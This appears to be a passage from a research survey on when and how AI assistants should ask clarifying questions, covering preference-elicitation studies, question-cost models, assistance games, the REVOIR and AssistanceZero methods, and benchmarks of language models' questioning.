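To discover a missing goal, the observer has to let the person give an answer the observer hasn't thought of. *A Small Model Asks Better* (2026) defines an open-ended clarifying question as one that allows answers beyond a fixed list. By this definition, "Coffee or tea?" is closed, but "Coffee, tea or something else?" is open. Survey researchers have long used both kinds. According to *Too Open for Opinion?* (2025), open questions are particularly useful when nobody knows the full range of answers, and they avoid the bias that can come from offering a set of options.

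Closed questions are much easier to score than open ones. The assistant needs two probabilities per goal to calculate the expected gain from "Coffee or tea?", but "What would you like to drink?" has endless possible answers, many of which mean the same thing. This is one reason BED-LLM asks multiple-choice questions.

An assistant could instead ask a language model what is worth finding out, but the answer depends on which model it asks. *On Open-Ended Information Seeking for Information Elicitation Agents* (2026) gave several models the same objectives and the same candidate pieces of information, and the models differed substantially in what they preferred to seek. In *GuessingGame* (2025), a test in which models identify an object by asking questions about it, the models rarely asked open questions unless told to, although those questions tended to provide more information.

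*Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (Li, Tamkin and colleagues, 2023) compared the two kinds with real people, using a version of GPT-4 that newer models have long since replaced. The 388 participants spent up to five minutes conveying their views on one of three subjects: which articles they would read, when it is acceptable to steal a loaf of bread, or what a valid email address looks like. GPT-4 asked some of them open questions, asked others yes-or-no questions, and showed others invented examples to judge. Another group described their preferences in writing without being asked anything specific. GPT-4 then predicted each person's judgments of new cases.

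No type of question was best on all three subjects. Open questions did particularly well for articles, where they beat having people label existing articles. Yes-or-no questions led to better predictions than the written descriptions on each subject, though the difference for stealing bread was not statistically significant. For email addresses, only the invented examples significantly improved predictions over asking nothing. With 19 to 31 people per method and subject, the study could easily have missed smaller differences.

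People in this study could also type whatever they liked in answer to the yes-or-no questions. When GPT-4 asked one participant whether to allow subdomains and special characters in email addresses, the participant said yes to subdomains, no to the plus sign and yes to the underscore. Yes and no buttons would have lost most of that answer. So the study mainly compares ways of phrasing a question, and it suggests that a narrow question does less harm if people can answer it freely.

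A later experiment seems to favor closed questions. *Bayesian Preference Elicitation with Language Models* (Handa, Gal and colleagues, 2024) used GPT-4 to propose ten features that might make someone want to read a news article. The system kept a particle belief about how much each person cared about each feature, and asked people to choose between the two options whose comparison would provide the most information. About 40 people tested each version. When GPT-4 predicted which articles people would prefer, open questions worked far better than these comparisons. But the comparisons gave the best results overall when the Bayesian model made the predictions.

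The Bayesian model couldn't use open answers at all, so this result doesn't show that comparisons are better questions. The test also had people choose between pairs of articles, the same kind of task as the comparisons. Because the list of ten features was fixed, any interest GPT-4 had left out would have stayed missing. An assistant can combine the two approaches by asking an open question first and using the answer to build a better list for the closed questions.

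### When people don't have an answer ready

Even a complete list of goals doesn't help if the answer is wrong. People may misread a question or not know what they want until they see it. One of Li and colleagues' participants wrote that an email address should end in ".com" or "co.uk", and later accepted one ending in ".edu". Handa and colleagues asked people to rank the ten features by importance, but the rankings were poor predictors of which articles they chose. That may be partly because a ranking doesn't show how much more one feature matters than the next. The system's predictions also got worse when it used only its ranking of the features instead of their exact weights.

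Some people form a preference while answering. Ma and colleagues base their changing lists of goals on a view from cognitive science that people construct preferences when asked, instead of retrieving them from memory. In that case there may be no earlier goal for the question to uncover, and the options offered can influence the preference they form. Someone who hasn't thought about drinks may decide on tea because the assistant mentioned it.

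Li and colleagues looked for such an effect and didn't find one. People who had answered GPT-4's questions judged the test cases much like people who had only written a description. But the study compared the proportion of "yes" answers in each group, so it could miss individuals who changed their minds in opposite directions. Participants also reported that the questions raised points they hadn't considered, which is at least a first step toward forming a new preference.

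The wording of a question can by itself change a person's answer, even when their goal stays the same. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) asked people to compare clips of a vehicle collecting coins on its way to a destination. One clip might earn more points so far, while another shows better decisions. A person who knows exactly how the game is scored could reasonably choose either, depending on what "better" means. Changing only the question moved people toward the intended way of judging in some settings but not all. Training people or showing them the relevant figures had a stronger effect.

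The game's scoring stayed the same, so an observer that ignored the wording would have drawn different conclusions about the same goal. The likelihood P(a | g, q) therefore has to depend on the question's wording as well as its subject.

### The case for easy questions

Other mistakes happen because the options are nearly equally good. Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019), in *Asking Easy Questions*, use a standard model of this. If two options are worth R₁ and R₂ to someone, the probability that they choose the first is

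P(1) = 1 / (1 + e^(R₂ − R₁))

People also sometimes have the option of saying "about equal". A constant δ then represents the smallest difference they can notice:

P(1) = 1 / (1 + e^(δ + R₂ − R₁))

P(about equal) = (e^(2δ) − 1) P(1) P(2)

The table shows the results for δ = 1, the value that Bıyık and colleagues used in their simulations.

| Difference in value | Wrong choice, two options | Wrong choice, with "about equal" | "About equal" |
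|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 38% | 18% | 44% |
| 1 | 27% | 12% | 38% |
| 3 | 5% | 2% | 10% |

In the main example, a robot has to learn how fast to move when it reaches for a plate. The ideal speed could be anything from 0 to 10 m/s. Asking "4.9 or 5.1 m/s?" splits the range in half, but hardly anyone could tell the two speeds apart. Asking "2 or 8 m/s?" splits the range at the same point and is much easier to answer. If an option loses 1 unit of value for every m/s away from the ideal, the first question provides about 0.007 bits of information and the second about 0.76.

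Information gain already favors questions that are easy to answer, because it is low when even someone who knew the goal couldn't predict the answer. Volume removal, a popular alternative, scores a question by how much probability the answer is expected to rule out. When answers are unreliable, a question with two identical options gets the highest possible score from volume removal, because the person is equally likely to choose either.

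Bıyık and colleagues compared the two measures with 15 people in driving and object-tossing simulations and 12 people using a real robot. Each person answered 15 questions chosen by each measure. Participants found the information-gain questions significantly easier, and in the simulations they preferred the behavior that the system had learned from those questions. The "about equal" option reduced wrong answers in tests with simulated people, but the real participants didn't have that option.

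The model assumes that people know what they want and make random mistakes. It doesn't cover people who misread the question or follow its wording, who may answer wrongly even when the choice is easy.

### Safeguards and their costs

Offering "something else" takes only a few extra words, but assigning it too much probability leads to unnecessary questions. Suppose serving the wrong drink has a penalty of 10 and asking a follow-up question has a penalty of 1. If the assistant hears "tea" but still assigns a 0.2 probability to tea being wrong, serving it has an expected penalty of 2, so it is worth asking "Or would you prefer something else?" If everyone wants coffee or tea, though, each of these questions incurs a penalty of 1 for no benefit. The assistant could estimate the probability of "something else" from how often people have answered "neither", but that count misses people who wanted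 something else and accepted tea to be polite.

Asking again requires a second answer from the person, and it helps with slips but not with misunderstandings. Suppose two goals are equally likely, 10% of answers are wrong, and errors are independent. Two matching answers then raise the probability of the right goal from 90% to 99%. If half of the errors are misunderstandings that the person repeats, two matching answers raise it only to 94%. Rephrasing the question can keep the person from repeating a misunderstanding, but the new wording may mislead them in another way.

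The assistant can also make unlikely goals less probable after each answer instead of deleting them. Choudhury and colleagues describe BED-LLM's threshold for deleting goals as a compromise between allowing for errors in the model and staying consistent with the answers. A lower threshold makes it easier to recover from a misleading answer, but the assistant then has to track more goals. This takes more computation and probably more questions before the assistant is sure enough to act.

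The last safeguard is to have the principal check the result. Checking takes the principal time, and clarifying questions may make people check less carefully. In *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), 180 people used an assistant for everyday decisions such as choosing an apartment. Half of them first answered two questions written by GPT-5 about their preferences. The researchers had prepared the assistant's replies in advance, and two out of every three broke one of the stated requirements.

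| | No questions | After two questions |
|---|---|---|
| Average time reading the reply | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |
| Accepted correct replies unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Accepted faulty replies unchanged | 39% | 52% |

Some of the extra acceptance may be justified, because the replies after the questions matched the preferences people had just stated, while the other group got options chosen at random. People pointed out the planted error less often with questions (30%) than without them (38%), but the difference was not statistically significant.

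In one task, the assistant asked whether people wanted to install a smart lock themselves. Its reply could match that choice and still miss the one-week deadline for installation. People in the group that answered questions accepted 60% of the replies with an error in a part of the task they had answered a question about, and 43% of those with an error elsewhere. They also pointed out the first kind of error less often (23% compared with 37%).

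The participants could see the requirements next to the chat, so a reminder on the screen was not enough. An assistant could check its reply against the stated requirements before showing it, which uses computation instead of the principal's time. This check would catch the missed deadline, but not a requirement the principal never mentioned.

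## What do questions cost the person, and when is it better to act and be corrected?

The flight-booking example used a cost of 3 for every question, with no explanation of the number. For a real principal, the cost includes the time it takes to read and answer the question, and to find their place again if they were busy with something else. The task may also stall until they reply, and a pointless question can make them trust the assistant less.

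A yes-or-no question takes a few seconds to answer, but recovering from the interruption can take much longer. *Agentic Coding Needs Proactivity, Not Just Autonomy* (2026) cites a 2024 study of software developers by Meyer and colleagues, in which recovery took 10 to 15 minutes for bug fixes and 30 to 60 minutes for work on architecture or security. Those figures are for on-screen interruptions in general, and a question about the task someone is already doing probably disrupts them less.

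How long a question delays a task depends mostly on whether the person is there to answer it. Suppose they start a 40-minute task and go to lunch. If the assistant stops after five minutes to ask something and waits, 35 minutes of work will still be left when they return, however short their answer is.

### What people say about being asked

In the experiment by Zheng and colleagues, half of the 180 participants answered two questions before the assistant replied, and the questions seemed to bother them very little. On average, they rated the extra effort of answering 2.8 on a seven-point scale and the usefulness of the questions about 8 out of 10. They felt better understood and were slightly more satisfied than participants who got no questions, but their trust in the assistant was not significantly different.

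The questions also saved some work later. Participants who had answered them asked for changes to 40% of the replies, compared with 54% in the other group, and requests based on personal taste fell from 19% to 11%. They spent about 26 seconds less reading each reply and 21 seconds less evaluating it. These times exclude answering the two questions, so participants saved time overall only if that took less than about 46 seconds. Some of the saving came from checking less carefully, since this group accepted more of the faulty replies.

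These were unusually good questions. The researchers had GPT-5 write 54 candidates, kept the 18 that two raters liked best, and gave each one two options with a benefit and a downside. *Clarifying the Path to User Satisfaction* (2024) found that worse questions can frustrate and confuse people, and that specific questions work better than generic ones.

People may put up with more than two questions. In *An Empirical Study of Clarifying Question-Based Systems* (2020), online participants answered an average of 11.4 questions per product while a system tried to identify what they were looking for. Afterwards, half said they would be willing to answer between 6 and 10. The participants were paid, so both numbers probably overestimate how many questions ordinary shoppers would answer.

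### The wrong moment

Whether people welcome a message or find it annoying can depend on when it arrives. Kuo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Developer Interaction Patterns with Proactive AI*, followed 15 professional developers for five working days while an AI assistant offered unprompted suggestions about their code. Developers opened 52% of the suggestions that appeared just after they had committed a finished piece of work. They opened only 31% of those that appeared after they had rejected one of the assistant's edits and dismissed 62%, and one participant compared these suggestions to advertising.

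The closest thing to a clarifying question was a suggestion shown when the assistant classified a request as ambiguous. Developers opened 46% of the 35 such suggestions, dismissed 23% and ignored 31%, so an assistant that asks a question at such a moment can't count on an answer.

Developers took an average of 45 seconds to respond to a suggestion when the assistant had started the chat, and 101 seconds when they had started it themselves. This may be partly because they opened only the suggestions that looked useful. *Assistance or Disruption?* (2025) also found that people needed less time to interpret help from a proactive coding assistant. They felt more productive with it but also more disrupted, so the time spent on a message doesn't fully measure its burden on them.

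### Putting a price on a question

The simplest cost model charges the same amount for every question. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, use a fixed charge in one test of their assistant, REVOIR, and a charge per word in another. The second model gives each message a budget of B words. A message of w words then costs

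max(0, w − B) / B

With a budget of 50 words, a 40-word answer incurs no penalty, a 75-word answer incurs a penalty of 0.5, and a 100-word answer incurs a penalty of 1, equal to the value of a perfect result. This discourages the assistant from asking long questions or ones that need long answers. But the budget applies to each message separately, so ten short questions incur no penalty, even if each one interrupts the principal.

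Adding a time penalty for each interruption would fix this. Suppose the principal loses ten minutes to each interruption and spends half a minute answering each question. Three questions take up 11.5 minutes if the assistant asks them together and 31.5 minutes if it asks them at separate times. Grouping works well for the drink order, because the assistant can ask about coffee or tea, temperature and size in one message. It works less well if the second question depends on the answer to the first.

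The charge can also rise with each question, assuming that people get tired of answering. Suppose the first answer is worth 5 to the assistant's decision and each later answer is worth 1 less than the one before. With a fixed charge of 1, the assistant should ask four questions. If the charge is 1 for the first question, 2 for the second and 3 for the third, it should stop after two. To plan ahead with a rising charge, the assistant has to keep track of how many questions it has asked.

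### Acting first

Instead of asking, the assistant can take its best guess and let the principal correct it. Let p be the probability that the first guess is right, k the cost of correcting a wrong one, and h the harm done in the meantime. Acting first then has an expected cost of (1 − p)(k + h), while asking has a cost of c. The assistant should ask first if

c < (1 − p)(k + h)

Suppose the principal says, "Tell Sam the meeting is off." They know two people called Sam, and the assistant is 70% sure which one they mean. Answering a question takes the principal 1 unit of effort, and correcting a mistake takes 2. If the assistant only writes a draft for the principal to approve, a wrong guess does no harm beyond the correction. Acting first then takes 0.3 × 2 = 0.6 units on average, which is better than asking. If the assistant sends the message straight away, a wrong guess also does harm equivalent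 to 10 units. The average loss from acting first is then 0.3 × 12 = 3.6 units, so the assistant should ask.

This is the confidence threshold from the discussion of value of information, with the loss from a mistake split into k and h. The assistant should ask before drafting the message only if it is less than 50% sure of the recipient, but should ask before sending it if it is less than 92% sure. Writing a draft first makes most questions about the recipient unnecessary.

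The inequality applies when one answer makes the assistant certain of the goal. If the answer only raises the probability of a correct guess from p to p′, the assistant should ask when c < (p′ − p)(k + h). The table compares a perfectly reliable answer with one that leaves the assistant 90% sure.

| Harm from a wrong guess | Expected cost of acting first | Expected cost of asking, reliable answer | Expected cost of asking, 90% sure afterwards |
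|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.6 | 1 | 1.2 |
| 2 | 1.2 | 1 | 1.4 |
| 10 | 3.6 | 1 | 2.2 |

With a harm of 2, the assistant should ask if the answer is reliable and act first if it isn't.

A correction may not reveal the goal either. Suppose the principal wants one of eight equally likely drinks and the assistant starts bringing them at random. If the principal only says "no", the assistant brings an average of 3.5 wrong drinks, which cost 2 each, for a total of 7. Three yes-or-no questions would cost 3. But if the principal replies, "No, a large iced tea," one correction is enough, and acting first costs only 1.75 on average, even though the first guess is usually wrong. An open question such as "What would you like?" is better still if it costs 1 and gets a complete answer.

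### Mistakes that nobody corrects

The principal also has to notice the mistake. In Zheng and colleagues' experiment, people who hadn't answered any questions accepted 39% of the faulty replies unchanged. Suppose the principal misses the same proportion of wrong recipients in the assistant's drafts. Acting first looked better than asking when the principal caught every mistake, but it is now worse if the penalty for a missed mistake is more than about 5.4. Asking has a similar weakness, since people who had answered questions missed even more errors.

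Some users of AI agents seem to be moving from approving each step to correcting mistakes. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analyzed millions of interactions, including many with its coding agent, Claude Code. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports that experienced users more often let the agent proceed without approving each action, but also interrupted it more often.

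On the most complex goals, Claude asked for clarification in 16.4% of turns and people interrupted it in 7.1%, according to figures quoted by the software company Cosmic. We can't tell from these rates whether Claude asked too often or too rarely, because they don't measure how much each question burdened the person or what mistakes it prevented.

### Questions and corrections in one game

An assistance game can represent both options. Laidlaw and colleagues trace the idea to two earlier papers, by Fern and colleagues in 2014 and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues in 2016. At each step t, the state of the world is s, the person takes an action a^H and the assistant takes an action a^R. Both then receive the same reward R, which depends on a goal θ that only the person can see. They try to maximize the expected total

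J = E[ Σ γ^(t−1) R(s, a^H, a^R; θ) ]

where γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The assistant's reward depends on the person's actual goal, so it gains nothing by merely appearing helpful. Laidlaw and colleagues contrast this with the usual way of training chat assistants, in which people rate individual replies. A question rarely looks like the most helpful reply when a rater judges it on its own, and raters can be fooled.

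If we assume a particular model of how the person behaves, the game becomes a POMDP in which the hidden part of the state is the goal. Everything the person does is then evidence about the goal, whether they answer a question, correct a mistake or carry on working.

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues adapt this to conversation. In their conversational assistance game, the state includes everything said so far, and the person and the assistant take turns, starting with the person's request. The assistant can ask a question, give an answer or do something in the world. The reward is the value of the final result minus penalties for the messages and for any wrong actions along the way.

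In one version of the game, the assistant's first answer or completed plan ends it. In the other, the person can accept the result or correct it, and the assistant tries again after a correction. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues point out that earlier work on clarifying questions generally considered only the first version, in which an assistant has much more reason to ask.

### How REVOIR decides

REVOIR, published in September 2026, stands for "Rational Enquiry via Value-of-Information Reasoning". Like the methods for open-ended goal spaces, it keeps a particle belief. For factual questions, a language model proposes five possible intents behind the request and scores each from 0 to 10 for how well it fits the conversation. REVOIR then rescales the scores into weights that add up to one.

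The language model then writes five candidate questions and one candidate answer to the request. For each question, it simulates how a person with each of the five intents would reply, updates the belief, writes a new answer and estimates how good that answer would be. The value of asking is the average of these estimates minus a penalty for the messages.

To calculate the value of acting, REVOIR starts with the estimated quality of the answer the assistant could give now. If the person can make corrections, it adds the expected benefit of trying again after a correction, minus the burden of making the correction. It asks the best question only if asking has a higher value than acting.

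One test request was "Who played Santa in Miracle on 34th St?" The answer is Edmund Gwenn for the 1947 film and Richard Attenborough for the 1994 remake. Suppose REVOIR gives the original film a weight of 0.6 and the remake 0.4. A correct answer scores 1, and each question or correction subtracts 0.1.

| | Value of answering "Edmund Gwenn" | Value of asking which film |
|---|---|---|
| The first answer is final | 0.6 | 1 − 0.1 = 0.9 |
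| The person can correct it | 0.6 + 0.4 × (1 − 0.1) = 0.96 | 0.9 |

REVOIR should ask when its answer is final and guess when the person can correct it. Even when the person can correct it, asking is still better if a correction costs more than 0.25. The inequality gives the same threshold for p = 0.6, c = 0.1 and h = 0.

To save computation, REVOIR assumes that the probability of a correction is 1 minus the largest weight, which is 0.4 here, regardless of the answer. This can overestimate the value of acting. For example, an answer that named the actors in both films would satisfy everyone and be worth 1, but the formula would still add 0.36 for a correction that nobody would make.

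### Answering ambiguous questions

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested REVOIR on CondAmbigQA, a set of 2,000 factual questions that each have several valid interpretations. GPT-4o-mini simulated the user and scored the final answers from 0 to 1. The assistant could ask the simulated user up to ten questions, and in the second version the user could make up to five corrections.

The table shows results with Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from 2024. REVOIR's budgets are in words per message for the assistant and the user. REIGN is a version of REVOIR that maximizes information gain, and ReAct is a common method in which the model reasons in writing before each action. "Clarifications" means questions plus corrections.

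| Method | Questions, first answer final | Score | Clarifications, user can correct | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 3.80 | 0.541 | 5.09 | 0.568 |
| REIGN, 200/100 words | 5.32 | 0.540 | 6.91 | 0.577 |
| REVOIR, 100/50 words | 1.94 | 0.537 | 2.24 | 0.564 |
| REVOIR, 200/100 words | 3.95 | 0.544 | 3.07 | 0.562 |
| REVOIR, 400/200 words | 5.57 | 0.553 | 3.85 | 0.562 |

When the first answer was final, REVOIR did about as well as ReAct with a similar number of questions. It had an advantage when the user could make corrections. REVOIR then asked fewer questions at all seven budgets, and its total number of clarifications fell at six of them. ReAct and REIGN needed more clarifications than before, even though corrections gave them another way to learn what the user meant.

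At the smallest budget, REVOIR's total of questions and corrections rose from 1.94 to 2.24, because the corrections outnumbered the questions it saved. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues used this budget for their main comparisons with larger models. The totals count questions and corrections equally, but a real person may find one more burdensome than the other.

All the differences in score are small. Answering at once without clarification scored 0.495, and an assistant that had seen the correct answer and put it in its own words scored 0.619. Among methods whose first answer was final, the highest score was 0.564, which came from generating 20 ReAct responses and choosing the best. That method used more than three times as much computation as REVOIR did at its most computationally intensive setting.

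One result suggests that a model can cover several interpretations in its answer instead of asking or guessing. When Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite answered immediately with some reasoning, it did better than every method that asked questions. Its answers tended to cover several interpretations, such as listing four or five actors in reply to the question about Santa. The scoring didn't penalize long answers, so it didn't account for the principal's extra reading.

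It is harder to judge how much the results depend on the simulated user. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues had people read 89 of the conversations and say whether the last answer would have satisfied them. These readers agreed with the simulator in 72 cases, but in only 8 of the 18 where it rated the answer unsatisfactory. Real users might therefore make fewer corrections. In another test, a fifth of the simulated user's replies were inattentive, such as "Just go with your best guess." REVOIR still had the highest scores when the first answer was final.

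### Learning household preferences

The second benchmark, ADAPT, simulates a kitchen in which an assistant prepares breakfast for someone with hidden preferences, such as using non-dairy milk or serving drinks first. The score is the percentage of preferences the assistant satisfies. The user can answer questions but can't make corrections, so these results concern only when to ask. All the methods in the table used Llama-3.1-70B.

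| Method | Known people | New people | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never asks | 27.5% | 28.6% | 0 |
| ReAct | 36.1% | 36.8% | 2.3–2.4 |
| Fine-tuned to ask | 44.1% | 42.9% | 9.5–9.8 |
| Always asks | 52.1% | 50.8% | 22.2–22.4 |
| REVOIR, no examples | 51.5% | 49.5% | 2.0–2.2 |
| REVOIR, with examples | 58.8% | 56.0% | 2.0–2.1 |
| Knows all the preferences | 65.5% | 65.5% | 0 |

REVOIR satisfied 56% to 59% of the preferences, compared with about 44% for the fine-tuned assistant, and asked about a fifth as many questions. REVOIR's prompt included the full preferences of the "known" people for these results, so the right answer was among its examples when it served one of them. The figure for new people is therefore fairer. Without any examples, REVOIR was still about seven percentage points ahead of the fine-tuned assistant.

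How REVOIR stored its belief mattered at least as much as its rule for asking. The version in the table gives each preference its own probability, such as 0.7 for "prefers butter over oil". Another version used the same rule but kept six complete profiles of what someone might like. Without examples, it satisfied only 33% to 36% of the preferences, about the same as ReAct. Six profiles can cover very few of the more than 65,000 combinations that 16 separate yes-or-no preferences can represent.

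REVOIR may have stopped asking too soon. It stopped after about two questions, even though the penalty for each was only 0.0005, or a twentieth of a percentage point of satisfaction. It must have estimated that another answer would bring almost no benefit, yet an assistant with complete information did considerably better. REVOIR looks only one question ahead, so it can miss the value of two answers that are useful only together. In this test, it also had to ask all its questions before it started cooking, while the other methods could ask as they cooked.

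### An assistant that cannot ask

In Laidlaw and colleagues' house-building game, which has roughly 10^400 possible houses, the assistant can't ask questions. The person and the assistant can only move, wait, and place or break blocks, so the assistant has to learn the design by watching the person and being corrected.

A correct action scores 1 point and an incorrect one scores −1, so an action that is right with probability q has an expected immediate reward of 2q − 1 and is worth taking if q is more than one half. Suppose ten houses are still equally likely, and nine of them need the same hole in the ground for a foundation. Digging the hole earns an average of 0.8 points per block, even though the assistant doesn't know which house the person wants.

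Laidlaw and colleagues first tried PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method that adjusts an assistant's behavior according to the rewards it receives. Early in training, most blocks the assistant placed were wrong, so it learned to build almost nothing. Even after extensive tuning, the assistant completed only about 7% of the house.

Their own method, AssistanceZero, separates predicting the goal from choosing an action. It extends AlphaZero, the program that learned to play chess and Go. A neural network looks at everything that has happened so far and makes four predictions:

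- which actions are promising for the assistant
- how much reward is still to come
- what the person will do next
- which type of block belongs at each location

The last prediction lets the method handle so many goals. With ten block types and 1,100 locations, the network can describe its belief about the goal with only 11,000 probabilities, one for each block type at each location. Like REVOIR's separate preferences, these probabilities leave out some connections. If the walls are equally likely to be all wood or all stone, the network gives each wall block a 50% chance of being wood, without recording that the blocks must match. But once the person places a wooden block, the network can change its predictions for the whole wall.

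During training, AssistanceZero uses these predictions in a Monte Carlo tree search. In each simulation, it tries an action, samples the person's likely response, and estimates the reward from the predicted blocks. The network then learns from the search and from what actually happened. It needed layers that let it remember earlier steps; without them, the assistant's correct and incorrect actions roughly canceled out.

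### A model of the builder

AssistanceZero trains with a simulated person, so its assistant could learn habits that don't work with real people. Laidlaw and colleagues recorded five people building houses in 18 sessions and compared several simulated builders with them. After five minutes, people working alone had completed 42% of a house on average. A simulated builder trained only to earn points had completed 96%, and one trained only to copy people's actions had completed 17%. A builder that combined copying with planning had completed 44%, so the researchers used it to train the final assistant.

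They then compared this assistant with two others. One had learned to predict what a builder would do next, much like code completion. The other started from that model and learned to imitate an expert human assistant. The table shows average results with the simulated builder on houses that weren't in the training data.

| Assistant | House completed | Builder's actions | Share built by assistant |
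|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% | 245 | – |
| Predicts the builder's next action | 89.8% | 240 | 2.3% |
| Imitates an expert assistant | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% |
| AssistanceZero | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% |

AssistanceZero reduced the builder's work by about 27%, while the other two assistants made hardly any difference.

### Building with real people

Sixteen people then tested the assistants in the real game. Each built the same house five times, first for practice and then in four conditions in varying order: alone, with the imitating assistant, with AssistanceZero, and with an experienced human player who couldn't see the design either. On average, participants rated the imitating assistant's helpfulness 1.7 on a five-point scale, AssistanceZero's 3.1 and the human player's 4.0.

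With AssistanceZero, participants needed significantly fewer building actions than they did alone. They were particularly impressed by how it learned from corrections, as in the earlier example of walls built too tall.

The game suits this approach unusually well. Participants could display the design as a transparent blueprint over the building site, so they knew exactly what they wanted and could easily spot a wrong block. Breaking a block took one action and did no lasting damage. In the inequality, k was small and h was close to zero. An assistant that sends messages or spends money can't assume that k and h will be this low.

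Laidlaw and colleagues suggest training language models in a similar game. The actions are messages, one language model plays the person, and another judges whether the task was completed. The model being trained would be rewarded for the result of the whole conversation, so a question that improved the result could increase the reward even if it was unhelpful as a reply on its own.

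## How well do language models decide when and what to ask?

To ask well, an assistant has to notice that it lacks information it needs, choose a question that will get it, and then use the answer. An overall success rate doesn't separate these abilities, because a model that never asks can fail as often as one that asks good questions but misreads the answers.

### Noticing that something is missing

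Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *LHAW*, took long tasks with complete instructions and had a language model delete one or two pieces of information. The missing piece could be the goal (what to produce), a constraint (such as a budget), an input (which file to use) or context (who "the team" is). They then ran agents on each incomplete task several times and sorted the tasks by what happened:

- **Outcome-critical:** the agents failed every time.
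- **Divergent:** the agents succeeded at least once, but the results varied.
- **Benign:** the agents succeeded every time, so they must have inferred what was missing.

Some deletions only turned the task into a different valid one. For example, "Find all users aged 18 to 34" might become "Find all users". Pu and colleagues discarded these and kept 285 incomplete tasks from three benchmarks.

The table shows results on 100 tasks from MCP-Atlas, which tests how well agents use software tools. Half of these tasks were outcome-critical. Each model had three attempts at each task, and a task counted as solved if at least one succeeded. A user simulator answered questions about the deleted information. The last column is the gain in percentage points divided by the total number of questions.

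| Model | Complete request | Incomplete, no questions | Incomplete, questions allowed | Attempts with a question | Points gained per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 100% | 47% | 78% | 73% | 0.15 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100% | 46% | 72% | 63% | 0.16 |
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 42% | 74% | 97% | 0.07 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 87% | 39% | 71% | 73% | 0.17 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93% | 44% | 65% | 50% | 0.15 |

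Asking recovered between 43% and 67% of what each model had lost. The first three models start at 100% because Pu and colleagues chose tasks that each of them had already solved. Results vary between runs, so some of the drop would probably have happened without any deletions, but this variation alone would not explain a drop of more than 50 points. The percentages of attempts in which a model asked a question are also uncertain, because other counts in the paper imply lower percentages, such as 56% for Sonnet. Newer models have since replaced all five.

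GPT-5.2 asked in nearly every attempt, so it rarely had to judge whether a question was needed. How often the other models asked depended heavily on the kind of task. On SWE-Bench Pro, where agents fix real software, Sonnet asked in only 11% of attempts and did no better when allowed to ask. Gemini 3 Flash never asked. GPT-5.2 asked in 81% of attempts, and its success rate rose from 69% to 91%.

A vague detail can be harder for agents to notice than a missing one. When Pu and colleagues replaced a detail with words like "the file" instead of deleting it, agents often made a confident but wrong assumption.

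Models can also take into account, at least roughly, how much a question burdens the user. Across 300 attempts on MCP-Atlas, Sonnet asked 124 questions when its instructions described the user as very busy, 186 when they gave no description, and 266 when they said the user was waiting to answer. Its average progress on the tasks rose by 16.7, 23.3 and 25.6 points respectively. The increase from 124 to 186 questions added about 0.11 points per extra question, while the increase from 186 to 266 added only 0.03, so Sonnet seems to have dropped its least useful questions first.

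### Choosing the question

The most recent test, which Tang and colleagues published in November 2026, suggests that models are still poor at working out which facts matter. It has 43 planning tasks, such as scheduling rides or assigning staff. The agent gets a short request and incomplete records. An operator, who is a person or a user simulator, knows several facts about the day that the records leave out.

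Some of these facts change the best plan. Others, which Tang and colleagues call twins, only look as if they might. In one task, vehicle 1 has to be back by 10:00, which affects the best routes. Vehicle 2 has to be back by 10:40, but the best plan is the same with or without that deadline. An agent that understands its own plan should ask about vehicle 1's deadline but not vehicle 2's.

When the request included all the facts, four frontier models produced first plans that were impossible to carry out on 5% to 28% of tasks. When the models had to ask for the facts, the share rose to between 58% and 98%. They uncovered 39% to 52% of the facts that mattered and 32% to 41% of the paired facts that didn't. Each model's rate was only 5 to 11 percentage points higher for the facts that mattered, so most of its questions could have come from a checklist.

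The operator in this test answers only questions about specific objects, so asking "Any other constraints?" yields no information. This rule stops an agent from collecting every fact with one question, but it makes the test harsh because it also rules out the open question that a sensible assistant would probably ask first.

Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) studied which missing facts matter when an agent fixes software. They had GPT-5 rewrite 500 bug reports to leave out certain kinds of information. An agent based on the open model Seed OSS 36B then worked on 700 of the rewritten reports. It succeeded on 23.7% of them, compared with 43.8% for the complete versions.

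The study compared the kinds of information using Shapley values, which average the difference an item makes across all combinations of the other items. Error information, such as a program's crash message, had the highest value (0.183). Implementation details came next (0.098), and a description of the expected behavior was further down (0.057). The margins of error overlap, so this order is tentative.

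Vijayvargiya and colleagues also argue that people tend to leave out the wrong things. According to their text, 65% of vague reports lack the expected behavior and 33% lack error information, but the two figures are swapped in their table. If the table is right, the information people most often omit is also the most useful, and much of the supposed mismatch disappears.

A question about an important fact is still useless if the user can't answer it. Vijayvargiya and colleagues counted a question as answerable if the complete report contained the answer and the shortened one didn't. Answerable questions tended to be about things the user could see or copy, such as an error message or the Python version. Unanswerable ones were often about the program's internals ("What is the middleware execution order?"). This measure is approximate, since a real user might not remember everything in the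 report, or might find out more by running a quick test.

### Using the answer

In *Shoot First, Ask Questions Later?*, Grand, Pepe and colleagues (2025) used a version of the board game Battleship to study asking questions separately from using the answers. A captain searches for four hidden ships on an 8 × 8 grid. On each turn, the captain either shoots at a square or asks a yes-or-no question of a partner who can see the ships. The captain can ask up to 15 questions and take up to 40 shots. Forty-two people played 126 games in pairs. When a language model was captain, GPT-5 answered its questions.

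The researchers also wrote a program that keeps a particle belief, a weighted sample of boards that fit what the captain knows. It can help the captain in three ways:

- **Questions:** The language model proposes up to ten questions and a model translates each into code. The program runs the code on the sampled boards and picks the question with the highest expected information gain.
- **Shots:** The program shoots at the square most likely to contain a ship.
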